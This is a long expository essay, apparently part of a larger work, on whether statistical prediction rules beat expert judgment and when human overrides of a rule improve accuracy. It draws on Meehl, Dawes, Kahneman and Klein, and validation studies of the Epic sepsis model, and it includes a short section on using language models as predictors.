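Later research found a larger average gain from the same procedure, known in this field as bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies with 52 tasks, from assessing heart disease to guessing runners' marathon times. It found that the models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The judges' own accuracy averaged 0.42 across 43 tasks in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined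 by the Lens Model Equation*, and only 0.22 in psychology, so a gain of 0.07 would not make a poor forecaster a good one.

It is also unclear how much of this gain applies to experts, or whether they benefit more than novices. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis, models improved on novices by 0.12 and on experts by 0.03, with an interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10, which includes zero. After they corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, the average gain rose to 0.23, and the gain was larger over experts (0.22) than over novices (0.17). The corrected analysis used fewer tasks, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

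Whether a model beats an expert can depend on how the researcher prepares the data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly, compared with about 72% for the weighted-sum models built to copy them. However, some of the ratios had very skewed distributions, which work poorly in a weighted sum. After Goldberg rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they copied.

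### Random and equal weights

A model of a judge might succeed because it preserves the judge's knowledge and removes the noise. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this idea by building formulas that contained almost none of that knowledge. They put all the facts on a common scale and decided in advance which direction each one pointed, for instance that higher test scores predict higher grades. Then they chose the size of each weight at random. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five studies, along with one formula that gave every fact equal weight. The average correlations with the true outcomes were:

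| Prediction task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
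| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

The random formulas did about as well overall as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than those models every time. The judges' weights therefore added little beyond whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. The judges' figure of 0.19 in the fourth row warrants some caution because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students in that study.

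The table also shows roughly how much inconsistency matters. In the first row, replacing the judges with their models closes about a sixth of the gap between the judges and the fitted formula. It closes about 70% of the gap for the Illinois students, and about 30% in each of the next two rows. The rest of the gap comes mostly from poor weights. These shares are net figures, because replacing a judge with a model also discards any useful departures the judge made from the weighted sum.

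Exact weights often make little difference because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to agree. If two facts, X and Y, are uncorrelated, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double still produce outputs that correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the outputs correlate at about 0.93. Facts about people often overlap this way. Dawes and colleagues mention grades and aptitude scores, which both partly reflect ability and motivation.

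A weighted sum can also predict well when the outcome is not itself a weighted sum of the features. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and summing the products. A plain sum with equal weights still correlated 0.97 with those values. Weighted sums work in such cases because more of a feature always pushes the outcome in the same direction, whatever the other features are. They would have much more trouble with a feature that is a good sign in some cases and a bad sign in others.

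Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing facts, measuring them and knowing whether each one makes an outcome more or less likely, but bad at combining them. His best example is a study by Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal at the time. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. Kaufmann and Wittmann list what appears to be the same set of cases. In their list, a model of the pathologists' judgments was no better than the pathologists, with a difference of −0.01. Making their judgments more consistent would not have helped, because they had weighed useful information badly.

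### Where equal weights fall short

Equal weights beat fitted weights on new cases in three rows of the table but lost clearly in the first (0.34 against 0.46). One likely reason is that the first study had about 78 patients for every score in the formula, while the Illinois studies had nine students for every fact, and shrinkage is much worse with so few cases. Dawes suggests that a formula may need 15 or 20 cases per fact before fitting the weights is worthwhile.

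Equal weights also do badly when some facts matter much more than others. Suppose two unrelated facts have correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 with an outcome. Predictions that use the best weights have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, and predictions that use equal weights have one of 0.495. If the facts' correlations are 0.6 and 0.1, equal weights still give 0.495, but the best weights give 0.61.

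Something like this may have happened with the psychiatric patients. Goldberg's simple formula for the same diagnosis added three of the 11 scores, subtracted two and ignored the other six. It gave all five scores the same weight, yet it reached 0.44, close to the fully fitted formula's 0.46. Choosing the right scores, and the right sign for each, seems to have mattered more than adjusting the weights. But choosing them takes either very good judgment or data on past outcomes.

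An agency with few records, or with no measurable outcome, might therefore reasonably use equal weights. Dawes gives the example of a graduate school that wants to admit people who will flourish in their profession twenty years later. The school can add up grades, test scores and recommendations without waiting to see who flourishes, though it then has no direct evidence that the sum predicts this. An agency with records on tens of thousands of people should be able to do better by fitting the weights, so an expert who outperforms an equal-weight table might still do worse than the best rule the agency could build.

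### Missing feedback and vivid cases

Dawes and colleagues blame a lack of feedback for how badly people with years of practice weigh facts. They doubt that many clinical psychologists check on their clients years later to see whether a diagnosis or prognosis was right. Those who do check may have kept no record of what they predicted, and people tend to misremember their predictions to fit what happened. Someone who maintains a formula can compare its predictions with the outcomes and change the weights.

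Some of the feedback experts do get is misleading. Dawes describes an admissions officer who takes a student's success as proof of good judgment, when much of the credit belongs to the program the student attended. In another example, which Dawes borrows from Einhorn, a waiter who expects a table to tip badly gives it less attention, gets a small tip, and concludes that he was right.

These mechanisms are plausible, but neither work measures how much of the gap between experts and rules they explain. The experiments on predicting reoffending offer some direct evidence, since the algorithms' lead over lay people was larger when participants got no feedback. But feedback doesn't remove inconsistency. The people who estimated the ellipses were told the right answer after every attempt, and models of their judgments were still more accurate than they were. Kaufmann and Wittmann's results can't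 show how much feedback helps, because they excluded studies that provided it, reasoning that people making real decisions rarely get any.

Memorable cases may also lead experts to weight evidence badly. Dawes imagines someone who objects to test scores by saying "I knew of someone" with an unremarkable IQ who earned an advanced degree. He cites experiments by Nisbett and colleagues in which single examples often influenced people more than statistics based on many cases. In terms of the lens model equation, this could lower an expert's accuracy in two ways. If an interviewer always gives too much weight to charm, G is lower, and a model of that interviewer will overrate charm too. Rs is lower when a striking detail sways the interviewer in some files but is overlooked in others, and a model would remove that error.

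A striking detail can also look rarer than it is. When Dawes was on the psychology admissions committee at Oregon, he told his colleagues that a formula would screen out the weakest applicants. He then secretly sent them some applicants who had failed the screening but had a particular strength that their grades and scores didn't show. Nobody noticed or rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a real chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant with a comparable strength who had passed. This shows that the screening agreed with the committee's judgment, but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

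The Pennsylvania parole interviewers had access to prisoners' records and also met them in person. Dawes and colleagues report that the board counted about a quarter of the released prisoners as failures over the following year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula based on the type of offense, the number of convictions, and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is also poor. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the seriousness of the crime had a correlation of 0.27 with the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential and 0.45 with whether the parolee had ever used heroin.

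The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviewers because it leaves out the 15% of prisoners whom the board refused to release, and some of those refusals may have been well judged. It also can't be used to determine whether the interviewers were distracted by vivid details, weighed the record badly, or were inconsistent from day to day. Fitting a model to their ratings would help separate these possibilities. If the model predicted much better than the interviewers, inconsistency was a large part of the problem, whereas if it predicted just as badly, they were giving the wrong weights to the facts in the record.

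## Conditions under which a rule loses its advantage

An agency that adopts a rule will apply it to people who weren't in any comparison study, often in a different place and years after the rule was built. Premise 1 can therefore fail for the agency even if it holds for the published studies. The risk of this depends partly on how closely the agency's task matches the one Meehl had in mind.

### The conditions in Meehl's question

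Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The studies of parole and college grades provide no evidence that a formula could plan a patient's therapy.

The facts must also be in a form that a machine can read. When Meehl looked back on his book in 1986, computers could still barely recognize written characters. A clinician might have to watch a patient's face and record the expression before a formula could use it.

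A rule can also lose its advantage when future cases differ from past ones, because it can only estimate a group's outcome rate from earlier people. In a group where three out of ten people reoffend, a forecast of 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). If the true rate rises to 50% and nobody updates the rule, the same forecast scores 0.29, while an expert who noticed the change and forecast 50% would score 0.25.

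Recht points out that, under Meehl's terms, an expert gains no advantage over a rule by knowing that a rate has changed, because the rule must be given the same information and can then use the new rate. If nobody foresaw the change, the expert can't account for it either. But an agency that has an old table and nobody to revise it isn't meeting Meehl's terms, and there the expert can predict better than the rule.

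### Outdated rules

Recht claims that populations change faster than people can update their rules. Technology companies call the resulting loss of accuracy "staleness" and constantly retrain their systems to prevent it. He says medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. He cites a study of how long clinical guideline recommendations stay valid, which is related evidence but not a test of risk scores.

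A better-documented case is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a weighted sum, and its weights are fixed. Epic released a second version in 2022, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first in August 2025, when its data were at least about ten years old.

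*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's model on the same patients, over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the old version's age, because Epic had also switched to a more flexible type of model and each health system had tuned the new version to its own past patients. Still, a hospital that keeps the old version is probably giving up accuracy.

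Using a rule can change the cases it predicts. Once an alert appears, doctors may order antibiotics and blood cultures earlier or more often, and researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not noticeably change after the switch.

### Moving a rule to another hospital

The best-known failure of the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model came at the University of Michigan's hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse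 than claimed, research finds*.

Part of this gap exists because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. So the drop to 0.63 reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what the model had to predict.

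The 2026 study gives a cleaner test because it used one definition everywhere. The old version had the same weights at all four health systems, yet its AUC was 0.65 at one and 0.84 at another. Differences between patients probably explain some of this. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good alert would be especially useful at these hospitals.

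Local tuning did not remove the differences. These are the new version's results at the four health systems in the 2026 study:

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that detects 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
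| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and the cut-off that detects 60% of cases varies from 14 to 37 across hospitals. Michigan would miss more of its sepsis patients if it used Emory's higher cut-off, while Emory's staff would get more false alarms if they used Michigan's. A rule can rank patients well at a new hospital and still lead to bad decisions because its cut-off was chosen for a different hospital.

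### When a transferred rule still beats the local experts

Grove and Meehl anticipated the objection that a rule developed elsewhere may not suit one's own clinic. If a rule has been 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies and loses 10% in the move, it is still ahead unless the local clinicians are much better than those in the studies, which a clinic has no right to assume. The "subjective equation" in each clinician's head also has to transfer, because clinicians trained elsewhere, under different supervisors and with different patients.

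This argument is a good answer to a clinic that rejects every outside rule on principle, but it applies only when the rule starts with a large lead over clinicians. In the meta-analysis of 136 studies, the average lead was about 10%, so a loss of that size would eliminate it. In about half of the studies, neither method had a meaningful lead.

Grove and Meehl add the condition that the clinic has no positive reason to think its patients are "extremely unlike" those in the studies. They suggest checking this by comparing demographics and diagnoses. That would reveal an unusually large number of cancer patients, but not that the developer had defined the outcome differently, or that local staff record a key fact later than staff did where the rule was built. Their reply fails if such differences reduce the rule's accuracy by more than its original lead over clinicians, and comparing patient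 groups can't show whether they do.

A clinic can find out whether a rule works for its own patients by recording how often the rule is right. Grove and Meehl say a trainee or a supervised clerk could do this, and that a few hundred cases would be enough. This is good advice for common outcomes, but a few hundred cases can be too few for rare ones. At MetroHealth, only 2.2% of visits involved sepsis, so 300 visits would include about seven with sepsis. If the rule detected four of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 18% to 90%.

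### Wrong, missing and late inputs

A mechanical rule uses the facts it is given, even when one of them is wrong. If a clerk recorded the invented prisoner's age at the robbery as 26 instead of 24, the rule would wrongly change his prognosis from "fair" to "good". An interviewer with the same file might learn the correct age by talking to him. Software can also introduce errors, as when a fault in a child-welfare screening tool produced incorrect risk scores.

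A rule may also lose its advantage when the data it needs are missing. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because the scores vary too much without one. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the remaining cases, it detects about 42% of the total. The omission may matter less than this suggests, since there was little time to warn anyone about patients who were already so ill. But the published accuracy doesn't apply to them, and a doctor still has to judge them.

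Information that arrives late can make a rule look better than it is. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test of this problem on about 77,000 hospitalized adults, published as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues' *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model had an AUC of 0.62 when the researchers counted every score until the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded scores from after doctors had recognized the condition, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

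This matters more for premise 1 than an ordinary loss of accuracy would. If a rule's success depends on an input that records the doctor's suspicion, its accuracy is not evidence that it could work without the doctor. The new version seems to have less of this weakness. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

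### Outcomes too rare to estimate

A rule based on frequencies needs enough cases to estimate those frequencies reliably. Burgess's parole study had a large sample for its time, but according to Recht, only 68 of the men had at least 16 favorable signs. One of the 68 committed another crime. The observed rate is 1.5%, but with so few men, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%. Burgess's data would be useless for predicting a much rarer outcome, such as murder.

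A warning is also less likely to be correct when the condition is rare, even if the rule distinguishes cases equally well. At MetroHealth, the sepsis model flagged about 4% of the patients without sepsis. Since only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, about four in five flagged patients did not have it. If sepsis were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, fewer than 3% of flagged patients would have it.

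An agency can get more cases by predicting something more common, such as any arrest instead of a serious assault, but then it no longer predicts the outcome it cares about. When a rule fails, an expert may fail too, because one expert usually sees fewer cases than an actuarial table includes. Experts have the best chance when they can reason about causes, as a surgeon might when a patient has a condition nobody has recorded before.

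An outcome that occurs in a small share of cases can still supply plenty of data. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) uses loan defaults as an example of a task where algorithms should replace people because defaults are relatively uncommon. A lender with a million loans and a default rate of 2% has 20,000 defaults to learn from, but a loan officer may see only a few a year.

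### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. Writing together, they agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. They argued that accurate intuition requires two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so the second condition depends partly on the first.

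Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether a judgment was right. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders thought of one plausible plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. They rarely compared options. This skill is limited in situations firefighters have had no chance to learn about, and Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding.

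Weather forecasters meet the conditions for some predictions. They can compare a temperature forecast with the result the next day. They are good at predicting temperature and rain but less successful with hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An agency should therefore ask whether its experts are good at the particular prediction it needs, rather than whether they are good at their jobs.

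A parole board meets both conditions poorly. Even formulas predict reoffending only moderately well, which suggests that the available cues are weak. Board members, like judges, get slow feedback on the people they release and none on those they refuse. Collins says in *Expertise* that most fields where simple algorithms beat experts lack one of the two conditions.

However, these conditions don't fully explain the evidence. Kahneman and Klein list detecting throat infections among the tasks on which algorithms had their largest leads in the 136 studies, yet a laboratory test can usually confirm or rule out such an infection within days. Either the doctors didn't see the test results, or they got quick feedback and were still less accurate than the rule.

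Meeting the conditions also doesn't prove that an expert would beat a rule. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion of them, so a commander can be much better than a novice but still worse than a formula nobody has built. A regular environment with good feedback is also a good place to collect data for a rule. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do better in extremely predictable settings, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

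The fire commander's strongest advantage over a rule may be that the rule would be hard to build and use. Kahneman and Klein say that an algorithm needs a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify its cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. A fire service would struggle to record the sounds and movements of thousands of burning buildings in a comparable form, and a commander has no time to fill in a questionnaire. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) similarly suggests that clinicians' methods may be about as accurate as a human brain can manage with limited information and time.

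### Using clinical knowledge inside a rule

Some expert knowledge can be turned into inputs for a rule. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but couldn't at first explain how. By asking them about specific cases, researchers identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A rule built only from the published signs would have left out part of what the nurses knew.

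*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) argues that clinicians provide information that frequency tables can neither capture nor outperform, but that a mechanical rule should still combine that information and make the final decision. In the first study, prediction models that used only clinicians' speculations did well against statistical regression models. In the second, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments.

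Dana and Thomas's first result is useful where frequencies are unavailable. A clinic with a new kind of patient could ask its staff which facts matter and how much, then apply their answers in the same way to everyone. This rule would be mechanical but not actuarial, and the clinic would still have to check its predictions against outcomes. Grove and Meehl recommend a similar procedure for clinics where a borrowed rule fails, and expect a formula based on the staff's pooled opinions to do at least as well as the staff. The second result supports that expectation, but it doesn't show that the clinicians' knowledge will be good enough for the decision.

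### Language models

A large language model can read a prison report or a nurse's notes without anyone coding them first, which relaxes Meehl's condition that the data be machine-readable. But whether the model counts as the kind of rule he defended depends on how an agency uses it.

An agency could use the model only to collect facts, such as whether a report describes an assault on staff, and enter them into a points table based on past outcomes. The table would still be an actuarial rule. The model's mistakes would be input errors, and the agency could measure them by having people read a sample of the same reports.

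Language models usually generate text partly at random, so if an agency asks one directly how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, the same file can produce an estimate of 30% on one occasion and 45% on another. A model used this way is not a mechanical rule. The agency could make the estimates reproducible by keeping the same version of the model, using the same instructions each time, and removing the randomness.

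Even then, the answer wouldn't be actuarial. Developers train language models mainly to predict text, then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A language model's answer of "30%" does not come from counting how many similar prisoners reoffended. It may reflect relevant statistics from the training text, along with much else. Recht's remark that people now call actuarial rules AI applies better to the sepsis model, which Epic fitted to recorded cases, than to a general-purpose chatbot.

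We can't infer from the older studies how accurate a language model's answers are. Their explanations for why rules succeed apply only partly to language models. A reproducible model avoids the inconsistency that makes human judges less accurate. But Goldberg's psychologists did worse than the best formula mainly because they weighted the scores wrongly, and a language model could make the same mistake. Trials of language models in medicine are more relevant, but only for the tasks and model versions they tested.

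Meehl's approach to testing clinicians can also be applied to a model. He allowed that a clinician might notice something no formula contains, but once the clinician had made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially." Suppose an agency runs a fixed model on 2,000 files and waits for the outcomes. If the model gave 400 people a 30% chance of reoffending and 180 of them reoffended, the actual rate for that group was 45%. Recording the actual rate for each of the model's estimates produces an actuarial table with the estimate as its only input. The outcomes must not have been in the model's training text, or the test could overstate its accuracy. The agency also has to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model.

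## What an override must achieve to improve on the rule

Premise 2 of the case against mandatory review is that reviewers who can override a rule lower its accuracy on average. Whether they do depends on what share of their changes are right, and simple arithmetic gives the share needed to improve on the rule.

### The man with the broken leg

Meehl's book describes a sociologist who has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the movies on a given night, based on facts such as their occupation and age, and ideally their past habits. The equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep predicting that he will go.

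The sociologist had no reason to put hip casts in the equation, because so few people are in one at any time. Grove and Meehl still consider such rare facts important, because a wrong prediction matters to the patient and there may be many different rare facts. If there are 200 of them, and each occurs independently in one case in 2,000, then almost one case in ten has at least one.

The example shows that a person who knows something the rule lacks can correct it, but not that experts' overrides are usually like this one. As Grove and Meehl point out, anyone can see that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows that a hip cast stops people from going out. But a parole examiner who believes that a prisoner's new relationship will keep him out of trouble could be wrong about both how stable the relationship is and how much a stable relationship reduces crime.

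Meehl's answer was to count how often such exceptions prove right. People do this badly from memory, because they recall the errors they could have prevented and forget the ones they would have introduced. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1874 that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

### The break-even point

Suppose a rule makes yes-or-no predictions and a reviewer overrides a share o of them. With only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the rule was wrong. Let h be the share of overrides that are right. Each right override adds a correct prediction and each wrong one removes a correct prediction, so:

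change in accuracy = o·h − o·(1 − h) = o(2h − 1)

This is positive only if h is more than one half. A reviewer who overrides 10% of cases raises accuracy by two percentage points if 60% of the overrides are right, and lowers it by two points if only 40% are.

Being right in half of all overrides is hard when the rule is accurate. If a rule is right 80% of the time, someone who overrides it at random will be right in only 20% of those cases. And because the rule is wrong in only 20% of all cases, a reviewer who overrides it in more than 40% will be wrong in more than half of the overrides and must make the predictions worse.

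The same reasoning shows how strong a missing fact must be to justify an override. The odds that Professor X will go to the movies are 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the fact must be more than 5.25 times as common on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes. A hip cast easily meets this standard. Suppose instead that he has a cold, which happens on 10% of the Fridays he stays home and 5% of the Fridays he goes out. The cold lowers the probability of a movie from 84% to about 72%. It is real evidence that the equation lacks, but a reviewer who predicted that he would stay home would be wrong about 72% of the time.

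If the reviewer could change the probability instead of the answer, lowering it to 72% would be an improvement. Small corrections can also improve predictions of quantities. If a formula predicts a grade average of 2.0 and the student earns 2.4, changing the prediction to any figure between 2.0 and 2.8 reduces the error. The correction has to go in the right direction and be less than twice the formula's error.

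Correct overrides can be hard to count because an override may change the outcome. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians predicted violence on a psychiatric ward. The predictions might have looked inaccurate because staff took precautions with the patients they expected to be violent. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this as one of many excuses that critics invent for individual studies without supporting data. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to dismiss the whole record, but a hospital that counts its own overrides still has the problem. If a nurse overrides a prediction that a patient is safe, and the patient then harms nobody under closer watch, the override will count as wrong even if the nurse prevented an assault.

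### How a less accurate reviewer can help

Suppose a rule is right 80% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 560 | 240 |
| Rule wrong | 140 | 60 |

The rule and the reviewer disagree in 380 of the 1,000 cases, and the reviewer is right in 140 of those, or about 37%. If the reviewer overrides the rule in every disagreement, accuracy falls to 70%, the same as the reviewer's accuracy without the rule. If the reviewer overrides a random half of the disagreements, 70 overrides are right and 120 are wrong, and accuracy falls to 75%.

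The assumption of independent errors favors the reviewer. Two methods that use the same facts tend to make some of the same mistakes, so they disagree less often. The rule still makes 100 more correct predictions than the reviewer, so if they disagree in only 200 cases, the rule is right in 150 of them and the reviewer in 50. Whenever a reviewer is less accurate than the rule overall, the rule must be right in most of their disagreements.

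But the reviewer doesn't have to act on every disagreement. Suppose the reviewer overrides the rule in only 40 of the 380 cases, where some unusual fact seems decisive, and is right in 28 of them. Accuracy then rises to 81.6%, although the reviewer alone would be ten points less accurate than the rule. To achieve this, the reviewer needs a way to tell good reasons for disagreeing from bad ones. Confidence won't be enough, since Kahneman and Klein agreed that it is a poor guide to accuracy.

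### Exceptions and ordinary disagreements

Grove and Meehl use similar arithmetic to argue that clinicians' overrides are usually wrong. When a clinician and a rule agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would have beaten the rules overall, but they rarely did in the 136 studies.

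I think this argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. The two methods tied in about half of those studies, and when two methods are exactly tied, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree. Also, a clinician who predicts without seeing the rule's output isn't overriding it.

Grove and Meehl recognize that a few good exceptions to a rule could be hidden among many bad ones. Clinicians sometimes disagree with a rule because they have noticed something special about the case. In other cases, perhaps most, they have given the wrong weights to facts the rule also uses, or weighed them inconsistently.

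For example, suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a clinician disagrees with it in 200. In 20 of these, the clinician has noticed a special fact and is right 16 times. In the other 180, the clinician has weighed the shared facts badly and is right 72 times. The effect on accuracy depends on which disagreements the clinician acts on:

| Disagreements acted on | Right | Wrong | Resulting accuracy |
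|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| All 200 | 88 | 112 | 77.6% |
| Only the 20 special cases | 16 | 4 | 81.2% |
| Only the 180 ordinary ones | 72 | 108 | 76.4% |

The last row illustrates a warning from Grove and Meehl. If we persuade clinicians to stop making exceptions for special facts but don't stop them from weighing ordinary facts badly, their predictions may become even less accurate. If research confirmed this pattern, Grove and Meehl would teach clinicians that the equation usually does better and that they should override it only occasionally, in clear-cut cases. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study of the question.

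A reviewer who can see the rule's output can avoid the 180 ordinary disagreements by accepting the output unless there is a special reason not to. The records of judges, managers and caseworkers can help to show whether reviewers do this in practice.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The break-even point of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a rule raises an alarm by predicting that a prisoner will commit a violent crime, and a reviewer overrides it and releases him. If the reviewer is right, the override avoids the cost of a false alarm, cF, which is the harm of holding someone who would have done nothing. If the reviewer is wrong, it incurs the cost of a missed case, cM. On average, overriding alarms pays only if:

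h·cF > (1 − h)·cM, which means h > cM/(cM + cF)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, overrides that dismiss an alarm improve on the rule only if h is more than 80%. When the rule predicts no crime and the reviewer raises an alarm, a wrong override causes a false alarm rather than a missed case, so h only has to be more than 20%. The same reviewer may therefore need much stronger reasons to dismiss an alarm than to raise one.

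A reviewer who overrides alarms can be right most of the time and still do harm if missed cases are worse than false alarms. An agency that considers a missed case four times as bad should set its rule to flag anyone whose risk is above 20%. Suppose it flags 100 prisoners who each have a 30% risk, and a reviewer releases them all. The reviewer will be right in about 70 cases and wrong in about 30. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 4, the releases raise the share of correct predictions from 30% to 70% but also raise the total harm from 70 units to 120.

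An agency that knows only that 70% of its overrides were right therefore can't tell whether they helped. It also needs to know whether the overrides dismissed alarms or raised them, and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Data on past prisoners can't show how much worse it is. Someone who thinks a missed case is only twice as bad would put the break-even point for dismissing alarms at 67%, and would approve of releases that were right 70% of the time.

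### "We use both methods"

Professionals sometimes say they don't need to choose between clinical judgment and statistical rules because the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where ideas can come from both clinical experience and statistics. An admissions committee can also learn from statistics on past applicants, and a statistician can improve a formula by adding facts clinicians used when they predicted better than it did.

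These improvements help with future cases, but a dental school still has to decide today about an applicant whom the formula favors and the committee doesn't. Grove and Meehl compare the call for compromise to a joke by the statistician Maurice Kendall, in which some people claim that the earth rotates from east to west, others claim that it rotates from west to east, and a few well-meaning citizens suggest that it does a little of each. When an insurance company's doctor examines an applicant and makes a recommendation that conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the actuarial finding.

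The reply is convincing for decisions with two options, such as admitting or rejecting an applicant. It is less convincing for forecasts of quantities, because two numbers can be averaged. Dawes and colleagues mention a study of business forecasts by Blattberg and Hoch, who recommended "50% model and 50% manager" where the managers knew things the models didn't. Averaging does use both forecasts, but if the company always takes the midpoint, a fixed formula produces the final prediction. The manager's forecast is one of its inputs, and the manager can't override the result.

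"We use both" is therefore an incomplete description of human review. If a person sees the rule's output and then decides, that person makes the final prediction by clinical judgment, weighing the rule's output as one of the facts.

### Early tests of experts who saw the rule's output

The psychologist Jack Sawyer called this arrangement "clinical synthesis" in a 1966 review of prediction methods. Meehl's 1954 book had already covered research that used a version of it. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his account of a study by Melton, in which 14 counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen. An equation predicted the same grades from high school rank and an admissions test. The counselors had both of those, plus an English test, two questionnaires, and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour.

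Eleven of the 14 counselors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were not significantly better. When counselors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the equation. That difference was only borderline significant, so on its own it is weak evidence that the counselors' changes made the predictions less accurate.

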